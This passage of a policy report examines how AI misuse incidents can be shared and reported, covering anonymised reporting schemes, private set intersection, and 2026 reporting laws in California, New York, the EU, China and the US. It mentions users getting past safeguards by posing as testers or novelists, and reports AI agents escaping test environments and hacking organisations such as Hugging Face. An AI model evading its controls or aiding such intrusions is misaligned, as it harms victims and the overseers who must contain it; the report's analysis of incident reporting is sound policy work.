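The order of tasks is probably the most useful indicator for catching a repeat offender, because an extortionist still has to get in, find valuable files and make a demand. But an investigator or classifier has to interpret it, and two developers may apply it differently. Before sharing such a pattern, a developer should test how often it also matches innocent users.

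Prompts raise harder privacy problems. In its checklist, CISA asks companies to include an adversarial prompt and enough of the model's response to show how an attack worked. But DHS and DOJ warn that messages written by users are more likely to contain sensitive information and need particular care. The freight company's intruder pasted stolen payroll files into the conversation, so sending all of it to other developers would spread the drivers' details further.

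A fingerprint would hide the text but match only identical wording. Developers could instead use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. But John Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) that they could often reconstruct short passages exactly from embeddings. A written summary is safer, such as "The user claimed to be a hired tester, asked for login tools, then ranked stolen files by ransom value." A developer could quickly write one by hand for a serious case, but not for every banned account.

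Legal protection also depends on the kind of misuse. The act covers threats to computer systems and the information on them, but not conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. The freight company's case qualifies because the intruder broke into its network. A fraudster who uses a model to write love letters to a victim may never threaten a computer system, so the act might not protect a developer that shares those prompts. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would benefit from an update to include threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers.

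### Sharing in the freight company's case

The developer in the freight company's case found the account two weeks after the ransom message. Under the Forum's agreement, it could tell the other five companies that the intruder got past its safeguards by posing as a tester. They could then search for similar accounts, since the intruder may have moved to one of their models. Neither the freight company nor the other four businesses would learn of the incident through this agreement.

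A warning through the freight industry's sharing centre would also miss any of the four businesses that were in other industries. The developer would do better to contact all four directly, or to send CISA their folder names with a summary of the conversation and ask it to notify them.

Sharing information in the other direction could also help. If the sharing centre had passed the intruder's address to AI developers that Friday, they could have checked it against their login records. A match might have led the developer to the account more than a week earlier, and from there to the other four targets. This would work only if the intruder used the same address for the break-in and the AI account, which a careful criminal would avoid. Thousands of people can also share one address through a privacy service, so a match would justify reviewing an account but not banning it.

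## Anonymised reporting schemes

Threat-intelligence sharing works best for details that software can search for, such as an intruder's address. It seldom reveals how a mistake happened, because the people who could explain it might lose a job, a client or a lawsuit. An anonymised reporting scheme lets them report the mistake to a neutral body, which removes the names and passes on the rest. US aviation has had such a scheme for 50 years.

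### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). *Secret is safe*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, adds that the airline, United, said it had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA did not know what to do with the information.

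The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in the first six months. The pilots' union said reports could not go to the regulator and proposed NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish a pilot. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, funded by the FAA.

### From a pilot's mistake to a public record

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and flies too low, but lands safely. The pilot describes the flight on an online form, which takes about half an hour to fill in. Controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and anyone else can also file, even if they haven't broken a rule. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with violations.

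Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They decide how urgent it is and group it with other reports of the same event. One of them may phone the pilot to fill in missing details. The analysts are mostly experienced or retired aviation staff, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

The form for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has a strip at the top for the pilot's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. Analysts then delete anything else that could identify the people involved, often replacing the airport's name with "ZZZ", and NASA destroys the original report.

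The pilot needs that proof if the FAA hears about the flight from someone else. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the case meets the conditions in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The mistake must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have filed the report within ten days of making it or of when they should have noticed it, with no violation on record in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that show the pilot is unqualified. NASA refers reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without anonymising them.

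If a report reveals a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends an anonymised alert to the organisation responsible. It sent 36 in February 2026. NASA cannot order a repair, but Los Angeles airport responded to one alert by promising to enlarge and move a painted marking that was hard to see in bad weather. In another case, pilots complained of blinding glare from a solar power plant in the California desert, and the plant's mirrors now point elsewhere.

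Some reports also go into a public database, with the reporter's own account and the codes analysts assign for searching. The FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share at fewer than 20%, and AOPA puts it at about 7%. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the agency does not verify the reports. Other pilots can still learn from an honest account of a confusing chart, even if some details are wrong.

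### Why the reports cannot give a rate

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now generally receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million. NASA expects 126,000 aviation reports in a year, according to its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing. Airlines forward about 107,000 of these from their own internal systems. Processing a year's reports costs about $3 million, or roughly $24 each.

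Report counts do not measure how safe flying is. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) concluded that voluntary reports cannot produce statistically valid safety measures, because the people who file them are not a random sample. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and were back to 106,087 by 2023. A rise can mean more danger, more flights or one more airline forwarding its files. Workers in some jobs also file few reports. In February 2026 mechanics filed 260 of the 8,846 reports, while airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695.

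Airlines fill part of this gap with data from flight recorders, which can cover every flight by a suitably equipped plane. The National Research Council pointed out that the data does not show what the pilot intended.

### Patient-safety organisations

American hospitals' reports have stronger legal protection than pilots' reports, but they have achieved much less nationally. Under a 2005 law, a hospital can send accounts of errors and near misses to a patient-safety organisation, an outside body that analyses them and suggests improvements. With limited exceptions, plaintiffs cannot obtain material that the hospital prepared for this purpose, although they can still obtain the patient's medical record. The hospital does not have to show that a lawyer commissioned the analysis, whereas a company usually must after a security breach.

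*Patient Safety Organizations*, a 2019 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that over half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation and that nearly all of those hospitals valued it. Some hospitals and experts told the inspector general's staff that the legal protection had encouraged participation.

The law also created a national database to combine what the organisations learned. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that only 3 of 44 organisations serving hospitals sent it any data in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one organisation said it collects 500,000 a year.

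The trouble is partly technical, because the database accepts only one standard format and about half of the 44 organisations used a version of it. HHS OIG had already found in 2019 that 31 of 74 organisations could not contribute for this reason. Converting the files costs money, and the organisations get back mostly broad trends that are of little use to an individual hospital.

Hospitals also distrust the database. Some fear that the health department will punish them for what they report, although a contractor removes identifying details and the department never sees the originals. State courts have interpreted the privilege differently, so hospitals cannot be sure a court will uphold it. According to HHS OIG, by March 2026 the agency in charge had acted on a recommendation to clarify how it protects the data but had not finished aligning the programme with other safety efforts or adopting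 newer technology.

It is hard to tell how much this has harmed patients. The inspector general found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018. Many things besides reporting affect those figures, and hospitals' own systems missed about half of the harm, so hospitals could not have reported it. The comparison with aviation is more useful for designing a scheme. NASA's analysts convert the reports they study in detail into a common form themselves, whether a pilot or an airline sent them. The hospital database depends on dozens of intermediaries that have to convert their own files and gain little by contributing.

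Organisations can also use strong privilege to hide incidents. Patient advocates alleged that some hospitals may report an event mainly to keep it from the patient's family. The inspector general did not establish that this happens, but an AI developer could be tempted to use a privileged channel in the same way unless the law let plaintiffs obtain its original logs.

### Verizon, the insurers and MITRE

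Security companies have had more success at pooling private cases, partly because they agreed on a format that leaves out the client. VERIS, a free format developed by the US telecoms company Verizon, breaks an incident into who acted, what they did, what they did it to and how that affected it. The freight company's case might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Victim | Trucking, 101 to 1,000 employees, United States |
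| Actor | Outsider seeking money |
| Action | Hacking with a stolen login, then extortion |
| Asset | File server |
| Effect | Loss of confidentiality |

(In VERIS, "misuse" means that an insider abused legitimate access. Someone who searched the records for AI misuse under that heading would find the wrong cases.)

Verizon combines its own investigations with those of many other organisations in the annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, and tells contributors to omit anything that could identify a victim. The 2025 edition covered 22,052 incidents, including 12,195 confirmed breaches, and reported a median ransom payment of $115,000. The freight company's chief executive could have learned from it that $180,000 was above the median, without any investigator breaking a client's confidence. Verizon acknowledges that its contributors are not a random sample, so its percentages may not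 hold for all breaches.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what reports on compromised AI agents should contain. It names VERIS as an example of a privacy-friendly approach that avoids narrative and uses categories broad enough for many reports to share. But pilots find the aviation database so useful because of its narratives. A category such as "hacking with a stolen login" covers both a break-in through a dormant account and one using a password that an employee typed into a fake website, and a company would prevent these in different ways.

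In 2021 seven insurers, including AIG, Chubb and Travelers, founded CyberAcuView to pool and analyse data on cyber losses. The joint company lets competitors combine commercially valuable claims data without giving one another their customer files. The pooled data can reveal little about AI misuse, however, because insurers seldom see forensic reports and seldom record whether the attacker used AI.

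MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, opened its AI Incident Sharing scheme in October 2024 with more than a dozen partner companies. Anyone can submit an incident through a website. MITRE anonymises the reports and shares them with a group of trusted members. Organisations that submit incidents can be considered for membership, which gives companies a reason to contribute that the hospital database does not offer.

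There seem to be no public figures on how many reports MITRE has received or how many warnings have come from them, so outsiders can't tell whether the incentive works. The scheme also grew out of MITRE's work on attacks against systems that use AI. The freight company had no AI system to attack, so its investigators might not think to report to MITRE. Pustozerova and colleagues add that MITRE's reporting work covers AI systems generally and does not capture details specific to agents, such as what an agent stored in memory or which tools it used.

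### Would the aviation model suit AI misuse?

A direct copy of NASA's system would exclude most AI misuse, because fraud, extortion and intrusion are crimes, and NASA forwards reports of crimes with the names attached. An AI scheme would have to distinguish offences by the person reporting from those by the attacker, and protect the person reporting in the second case.

The scheme would also need to offer people a reason to report. The FAA can promise leniency because it can suspend a pilot's licence. The freight company's investigators are more afraid of losing the law firm's business or breaking their contract, and no regulator can waive those consequences. Legislators could make contract terms that forbid reporting to the scheme unenforceable, but the law firm could still hire someone else next time.

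Compulsory reporting would address some of this. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation law, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identities from reports, and protects fair treatment for those who report. But Europe has enough airlines and pilots that an anonymised report is hard to trace, while there are too few AI developers for removing names to conceal the source.

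### How much detail six developers can share

Suppose a published report states that an extortionist got past a safeguard by using a coding agent's shared-project feature. If only one large developer offers that feature, readers can tell which developer the report came from. California faces the same difficulty with its anonymised annual summary of developers' incident reports.

A common test of anonymity is k-anonymity. In the version used here, a record may be released only if it reads the same as records from at least *k* − 1 other organisations. To meet the test, an editor makes the wording vaguer until enough records match. The six reports below are invented, each attributed to a different developer.

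| Developer | Product | Date | Crime | How the user got past the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coding agent | 3 March | Extortion | Posed as a security tester |
| B | Coding agent | 20 March | Extortion | Posed as a security tester |
| C | Coding agent | 9 February | Extortion | Split the task into small requests |
| D | Chatbot | 14 January | Romance fraud | Claimed to be writing a novel |
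| E | Chatbot | 28 January | Romance fraud | Claimed to be writing a novel |
| F | Voice assistant | 2 March | Invoice fraud | Posed as an accountant |

The editor removes the developers' names first. With the exact dates left in, all six records are still unique. This is what the editor could release as *k* rises:

| *k* | Records released |
|---|---|
| 2 | Two of "coding agent, March, extortion, posed as a security tester"; two of "chatbot, January, romance fraud, claimed to be writing a novel"; two of "AI product, first quarter, crime for money" |
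| 3 | Three of "coding agent, first quarter, extortion"; three of "chat or voice product, first quarter, fraud, false story" |
| 6 | Six of "AI product, first quarter, crime for money" |

At *k* = 2, other developers still learn about the false claim to be a security tester and can check how their own models respond to it, but they learn almost nothing about the unusual cases, C's and F's. At *k* = 3, the false claim disappears from the records too, because C's user did something else. At *k* = 6, the records are safe to publish but no longer contain anything a defender can use.

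The protection is also weaker than one would expect from the number of matching records. Developer A recognises its own report, so if that report is one of a pair of matching records, A has only one other source to guess. If a journalist already knows that A filed a report about its coding agent in the first quarter, they can learn from the *k* = 3 release that the crime was extortion, because all three matching records list that crime.

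Pustozerova and colleagues warn of a more deliberate attack, in which someone files fake reports to expose a competitor's incident. If a scheme releases matching reports once it has three, a company that suspects a rival of hiding an incident could file two fake reports that fit its suspicion and wait. If the scheme then releases the reports, someone else has filed a real one. Counting organisations instead of reports, and checking who they are, makes this much harder.

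Victims are easier to hide than developers. Many American trucking companies have between 101 and 1,000 employees, so the freight company could let a scheme publish the forgotten password, the theft of payroll files and even a rounded ransom figure. A sensible scheme would therefore publish much about the attack but little about the AI product, and send details of the failed safeguard privately to the other developers. Those developers might well guess which company the details came from, so limiting what they may do with the information would protect the source better than pretending that nobody can identify it.

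### Matching a ban to a break-in

Anonymising records also prevents anyone from matching them later. The freight company's investigators and the AI developer each hold half of the information about one case, but once an editor has removed the names and dates, nobody can tell that the two records describe the same case. The records therefore have to be matched before they are anonymised.

The simplest way to match traces from different cases is to use a trusted intermediary. The developer sends it the login addresses and other traces from banned accounts, and incident-response firms send traces from their cases. The intermediary compares the lists and contacts both sides only when it finds a match. NASA's analysts do much the same when they group reports of one event before removing the identities. A human intermediary can also spot near matches, such as a folder called "Dispatch_rates_old"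 and a trucking company that lost its contract rates. But the intermediary would hold many secrets, and both sides would have to trust its security and its ability to resist a subpoena.

Private set intersection is a method for finding the entries two lists have in common without giving either side the other's list. Exchanging ordinary hashes (digital fingerprints) of the entries would not protect a list of IPv4 addresses, the older type of internet address. There are only about 4.3 billion of them, so a computer can hash every one and match the results to the hashes on the list.

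One version of the method uses two secret calculations that give the same result in either order. Both sides first turn each address into a number using the same public rule. The developer then raises each number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number. The investigators do the same with their own secret power. The two sides then swap results, and each applies its own secret calculation to the numbers it receives.

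In this toy example, the prime is 23, the developer's secret power is 3 and the investigators' is 5. The address on both lists becomes the number 2. The developer sends 2³ = 8, and the investigators calculate 8⁵, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. The investigators calculate 2⁵ = 32 and send the remainder, 9. The developer then calculates 9³, which also leaves a remainder of 16.

| Address | Starting number | What the developer sends | What the investigators send | After both secrets |
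|---|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 2 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| Only on the developer's list | 3 | 4 | Nothing | 12 |
| Only on the investigators' list | 7 | Nothing | 17 | 14 |

Both sides see that 16 appears twice, and each knows which of its own entries produced it. The developer cannot work back directly from 14 to the investigators' other address. With numbers this small, it could find the address by trying every possible secret, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or a similar calculation that is just as hard to reverse.

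A variant reveals only how many entries match. Researchers would need that number for a capture-recapture estimate of how many incidents are missing from both lists.

The method does not prevent either side from submitting a false list. A curious developer could enter the names of a thousand companies to find out which had called in investigators. The parties could limit the length of the lists and have an auditor check that the entries came from real cases. The method also finds only exact matches, and a match on a shared internet address proves very little.

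Matching also creates a legal risk, because a match would be evidence that a developer's model had helped with a particular crime, and a plaintiff might ask for it. A developer's lawyers could reasonably advise the company not to look for matches. HHS OIG suggested a related approach for hospitals, in which each runs the same query on its own files and submits only the results. That might reassure developers that are afraid to hand over files, but those that fear the results would still need legal protection or a duty to take part.

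### The freight company's match

In the freight company's case, the bitcoin address in the ransom demand would make a better entry than the intruder's internet address, because a bitcoin address is long, practically impossible to guess, and unlikely to be shared with innocent users. The intruder used the model to draft the demand, so the developer may also have the bitcoin address in its records.

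Suppose the company's lawyer agrees in the first week to let the investigators enter it. There is no match for two weeks, because the developer has not yet noticed the account. When the developer bans the intruder and adds the traces from the account to its list, the two entries match that day. The lawyer and the developer then decide whether to talk. If they do, the investigators can confirm their suspicion about who or what wrote the scripts, and the developer learns that the attack worked and that the company paid.

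The developer would still have to warn the four other businesses itself, unless their investigators had also joined the scheme. But the intermediary would have both halves of the case, so it could publish a record that neither side could have written alone: "A trucking company with 101 to 1,000 employees lost payroll and customer files. The intruder used a former employee's login and tools written by an AI model, and the company paid a ransom of between $100,000 and $250,000."

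## The AI incident-reporting rules of 2026

Joining a matching scheme would be voluntary for AI developers, but several governments now require them to report certain incidents. The rules in California, New York and the European Union mainly cover severe harm, or dangerous behaviour by the most capable models. US federal agencies have added voluntary practices for AI agents that act without instructions. China goes further on misuse by requiring AI companies to report users who break the law. These rules probably don't apply to the freight company's case.

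### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

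Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

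A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

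Misuse by a user can count as a reportable incident, but only in narrow circumstances. If a terrorist released a nerve agent with a model's expert help and killed 60 people, the developer would have to report it. If a criminal gang closely directed a model through a cyberattack that cost $2 billion, the developer might not have to, because people were supervising the model. The California Legislature did not define "meaningful" supervision, so it is unclear how the law applies to an attacker who approves only the main steps, as the spies did in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

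The rule on stolen weights is also narrow. If a thief copied a frontier model and sold it to a hostile government, that rule would not require the developer to report the theft unless somebody was hurt.

Under SB 53, the developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may add what it learns later, but the law does not require it to explain the cause.

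The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review those reports. Nobody can obtain a developer's report through a public-records request. Unlike the federal cyber-reporting act of 2022, however, SB 53 does not stop plaintiffs from seeking the report in a lawsuit or regulators from using it as evidence, so a developer's lawyer has good reason to keep the description of the incident short.

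From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. California's register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for links to the finished reports, so the public will probably be able to read them. The first summary may contain very little, because the threshold is high and there are so few frontier developers that details could reveal which one was involved.

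Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop staff who handle critical safety risks from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This would not protect an employee who reported seeing the freight company's stolen payroll files in a user's conversation, because the danger was not catastrophic and the developer had not broken SB 53.

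California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", although that definition is what keeps most misuse out of the reports.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment aligned several key definitions with California's.

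The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident by the same four events and uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, so it treats misuse by a user the same way. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

New York's rules differ from California's mainly in the deadline. In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report from when it determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If staff have convincing evidence on a Monday morning, the report is due on Thursday morning, even if they still disagree about whether the incident qualifies. In California, they would have until the Tuesday two weeks later. The shorter deadline gets information to the state sooner, but the first report will probably be less complete, and New York does not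 require a second one.

Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They are exempt from public-records requests, even if the office passes them to another agency. From 2028 the office must produce an annual report. Besides anonymised totals, this can include recommendations for changing the act and anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could therefore discuss misuse below the reporting threshold, if the office hears about it some other way.

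New York can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act does not give victims a new right to sue.

Both states may accept compliance with a federal rule or guidance document in place of their own reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. California doesn't require the federal document to provide for reports to the state, so its Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving them. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send it a copy of each federal report.

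The new office can also write regulations, which could clarify when a developer has enough evidence to start the 72-hour reporting period or what "meaningful human oversight" means. But regulations could not easily make a $180,000 extortion count as a catastrophe under the act. By November the office had opened registration for large frontier developers, and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

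Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right starting point for all three states because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, but adds that California must make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. A reporting threshold that only disasters meet defeats much of the purpose of gathering evidence about which policies are needed.

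### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU sets lower thresholds for both models and harm. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. This class normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The duty has applied since August 2025.

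An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to make an incident reportable under the act, compared with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries for most misuse in California. Because the act includes harm caused "indirectly", it could also cover harm that a user causes with a model's help, whether or not the user supervised every step. But the act does not define how much property damage is serious, so a developer that discovers an ordinary case of extortion must decide for itself whether the damage qualifies.

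The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more precise instructions. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the act. Its reporting deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
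| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must update the authorities at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days. Under the code, it should report the chain of events, its response, an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. Developers should also look for incidents in police and media reports, and make it easy for users and other outsiders to report them. A developer that follows this advice would have a better chance of hearing from a victim like the freight company.

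Very little of this information has to reach the public. Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential material, and the act does not require the AI Office to publish summaries of these reports. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons across the industry. The AI Office could therefore collect good explanations of how safeguards fail without other developers learning from them.

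The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which it has in effect postponed along with the other high-risk rules. For systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay matters for hospitals that want to know about faults in diagnostic software, but it does not change what developers of general-purpose models must report.

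### China's duty to report users

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, address misuse directly. A company that discovers a user breaking the law with its service must act against the user, for example by issuing a warning or suspending the account, and must keep the records and report the matter to the relevant authorities. The rule covers services offered to the public in mainland China and sets no minimum level of harm, so a company would have to report even an extortionist who demanded a few thousand yuan. It sets no deadline for the report and does not require a public summary.

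Under separate rules from 2025, network operators must report larger cybersecurity incidents within hours. So if a big company were attacked, the authorities could hear from both the victim and the AI developer, unlike in the freight company's case.

China's rule on reporting users would be a poor model to copy word for word because it covers all illegal activity. In China that includes much political speech, so the rule also helps the state monitor its critics. Even in a country with freer speech, a duty to report every offence would send an agency many trivial cases and expose many private conversations. A narrower rule could list serious crimes, such as extortion and intrusion, and require only the details needed to warn a target.

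### The US federal practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies issued guidance for developers of autonomous AI agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

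NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The first seven cover preventing, detecting and stopping unwanted behaviour. Under the last three, developers coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

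Under the practices, an event counts as a control incident only if an agent's uninstructed actions break limits that its operator set. The event need not affect anyone outside the developer or involve hacking. For example, an agent that spent its operator's money without permission could cause one. According to Hoefer, developers can send information about control incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA.

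To prepare for such reports, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agent did and analyse the root cause. They should also set up a channel through which outsiders can report that an agent has harmed them. Such a channel would also help with misuse. If the freight company could easily ask a developer whether one of its models had written the intruder's scripts, the developer might find the account before its filter flagged it.

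The practices exclude actions that an attacker directed, including through hidden commands. The existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident already covers many such attacks, because it applies when someone has endangered a computer system or the information on it. In a control incident, the AI system itself causes the trouble.

There are good practical reasons to separate control incidents from misuse. After a control incident, the developer has to find out why the agent exceeded its task and fix the test environment or the training. After misuse, it has to identify the user, look for other accounts and warn the targets. The agencies say that most of what is new about these incidents comes from agents' autonomy and advanced hacking skills, and they had just watched several companies struggle with both.

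The distinction between misuse and an agent acting on its own is harder to apply when one incident involves both. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to copy one company's files, and the agent decides to break into that company's supplier as well. Investigators would need the agent's full log to establish that the criminal didn't order the second break-in, and the supplier would suffer the same damage whether or not he did.

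Developers also have to decide for themselves how serious an incident is. The agencies say some practices may depend on severity, but they list a common severity score as future work. Two developers could reasonably make different decisions about reporting the same event. Because the practices are voluntary, neither would break a federal rule by not reporting it.

### NIST's workshop and the White House process

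In May 2026, before most of the summer's escapes had become public, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents. It later published the findings as Internal Report 8621, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to a NIST bulletin. According to the report, monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents all need more work. NIST may update SP 800-61, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and write new material to help model developers prepare.

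Updating that guide will not necessarily bring misuse into it. At the workshop, Nelson (2026) explained in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that an incident in which AI is the victim or target fits a working definition that NIST shares with CISA's playbook. Nelson listed helping an attacker, for instance by writing more convincing phishing messages, as a separate role for AI. The freight company's investigators can use the existing guide to deal with the stolen files, but they would need new advice on how to tell whether a model helped, which evidence to keep and which developer to ask.

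The White House may eventually ask for more. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report hacks and other incidents to the federal government. Hoefer wrote in early November that parts of the government were still setting up the system for this.

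The task force's process could cover misuse that the three agencies left out, since the task force is interested in hacks and jailbreaks. But developers can't meet a deadline of "immediately" until they know which events count. If the process covered every jailbreak, a large developer could have thousands to report each day. If it covered only breaches of government systems, federal officials would not hear about the freight company case. Developers also need to know whether prosecutors and regulators can read their reports, because a candid report would record what their engineers knew and when.

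### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face breach

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to California officials, the July break-in by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's text supports them. The break-in does not fit the first three kinds of critical safety incident, because it killed and injured nobody and there is no sign that it caused anything close to $1 billion in damage.

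The fourth, deception by a model, requires no injury or financial loss. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission, and the test was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception. But breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deceptive, and the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. A different official might have asked OpenAI more questions, but the law does not clearly require a report.

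New York's act would not have required a report either, even if it had already been in force, because it uses the same definition. Its 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet that definition.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, according to GovAI. This fits the code of practice, which lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. The notification shows that a developer can inform a regulator about such an incident while handling the technical response. It does not prove that the law required notification, since a cautious company may report an incident even when it could justify not reporting it.

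The break-in would also count as a control incident under the federal practices, which appeared three months too late to guide OpenAI's response. They would have been even more useful in May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, behaviour that later led to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The practices cover uninstructed actions even when nobody outside the developer is affected. If staff had judged the May behaviour significant, they would have had a reason to investigate its cause and notify the government about seven weeks before the break-in.

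California's result led to calls for a stricter law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 before signing the narrower SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the first. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if, for example, a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if that harm had not happened. That wording fits the Hugging Face breach better, although OpenAI could still have argued about how much the risk had increased.

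Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach. OpenAI had already published its part in the break-in, so a new duty to report such events would place little extra burden on it in that case and would bind its competitors in future ones. OpenAI may still be sincere, and its request makes it harder for other developers to claim that wider reporting is unworkable.

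### Testing the rules on the freight company

These AI rules place their duties on AI developers, so the freight company and its lawyer, investigators and insurer do not have to report anything under them. The remaining question is whether the developer has to report the account it banned.

The extortion is far below California's $1 billion threshold. A single incident would have to include more than 5,500 payments of $180,000 to reach it. Even then, the developer could point out that the intruder had directed the work and that the model had neither helped with a weapon of mass destruction nor escaped anyone's control. Changing the dollar figure would not solve this second problem. New York's act has the same wording, so it would not apply either.

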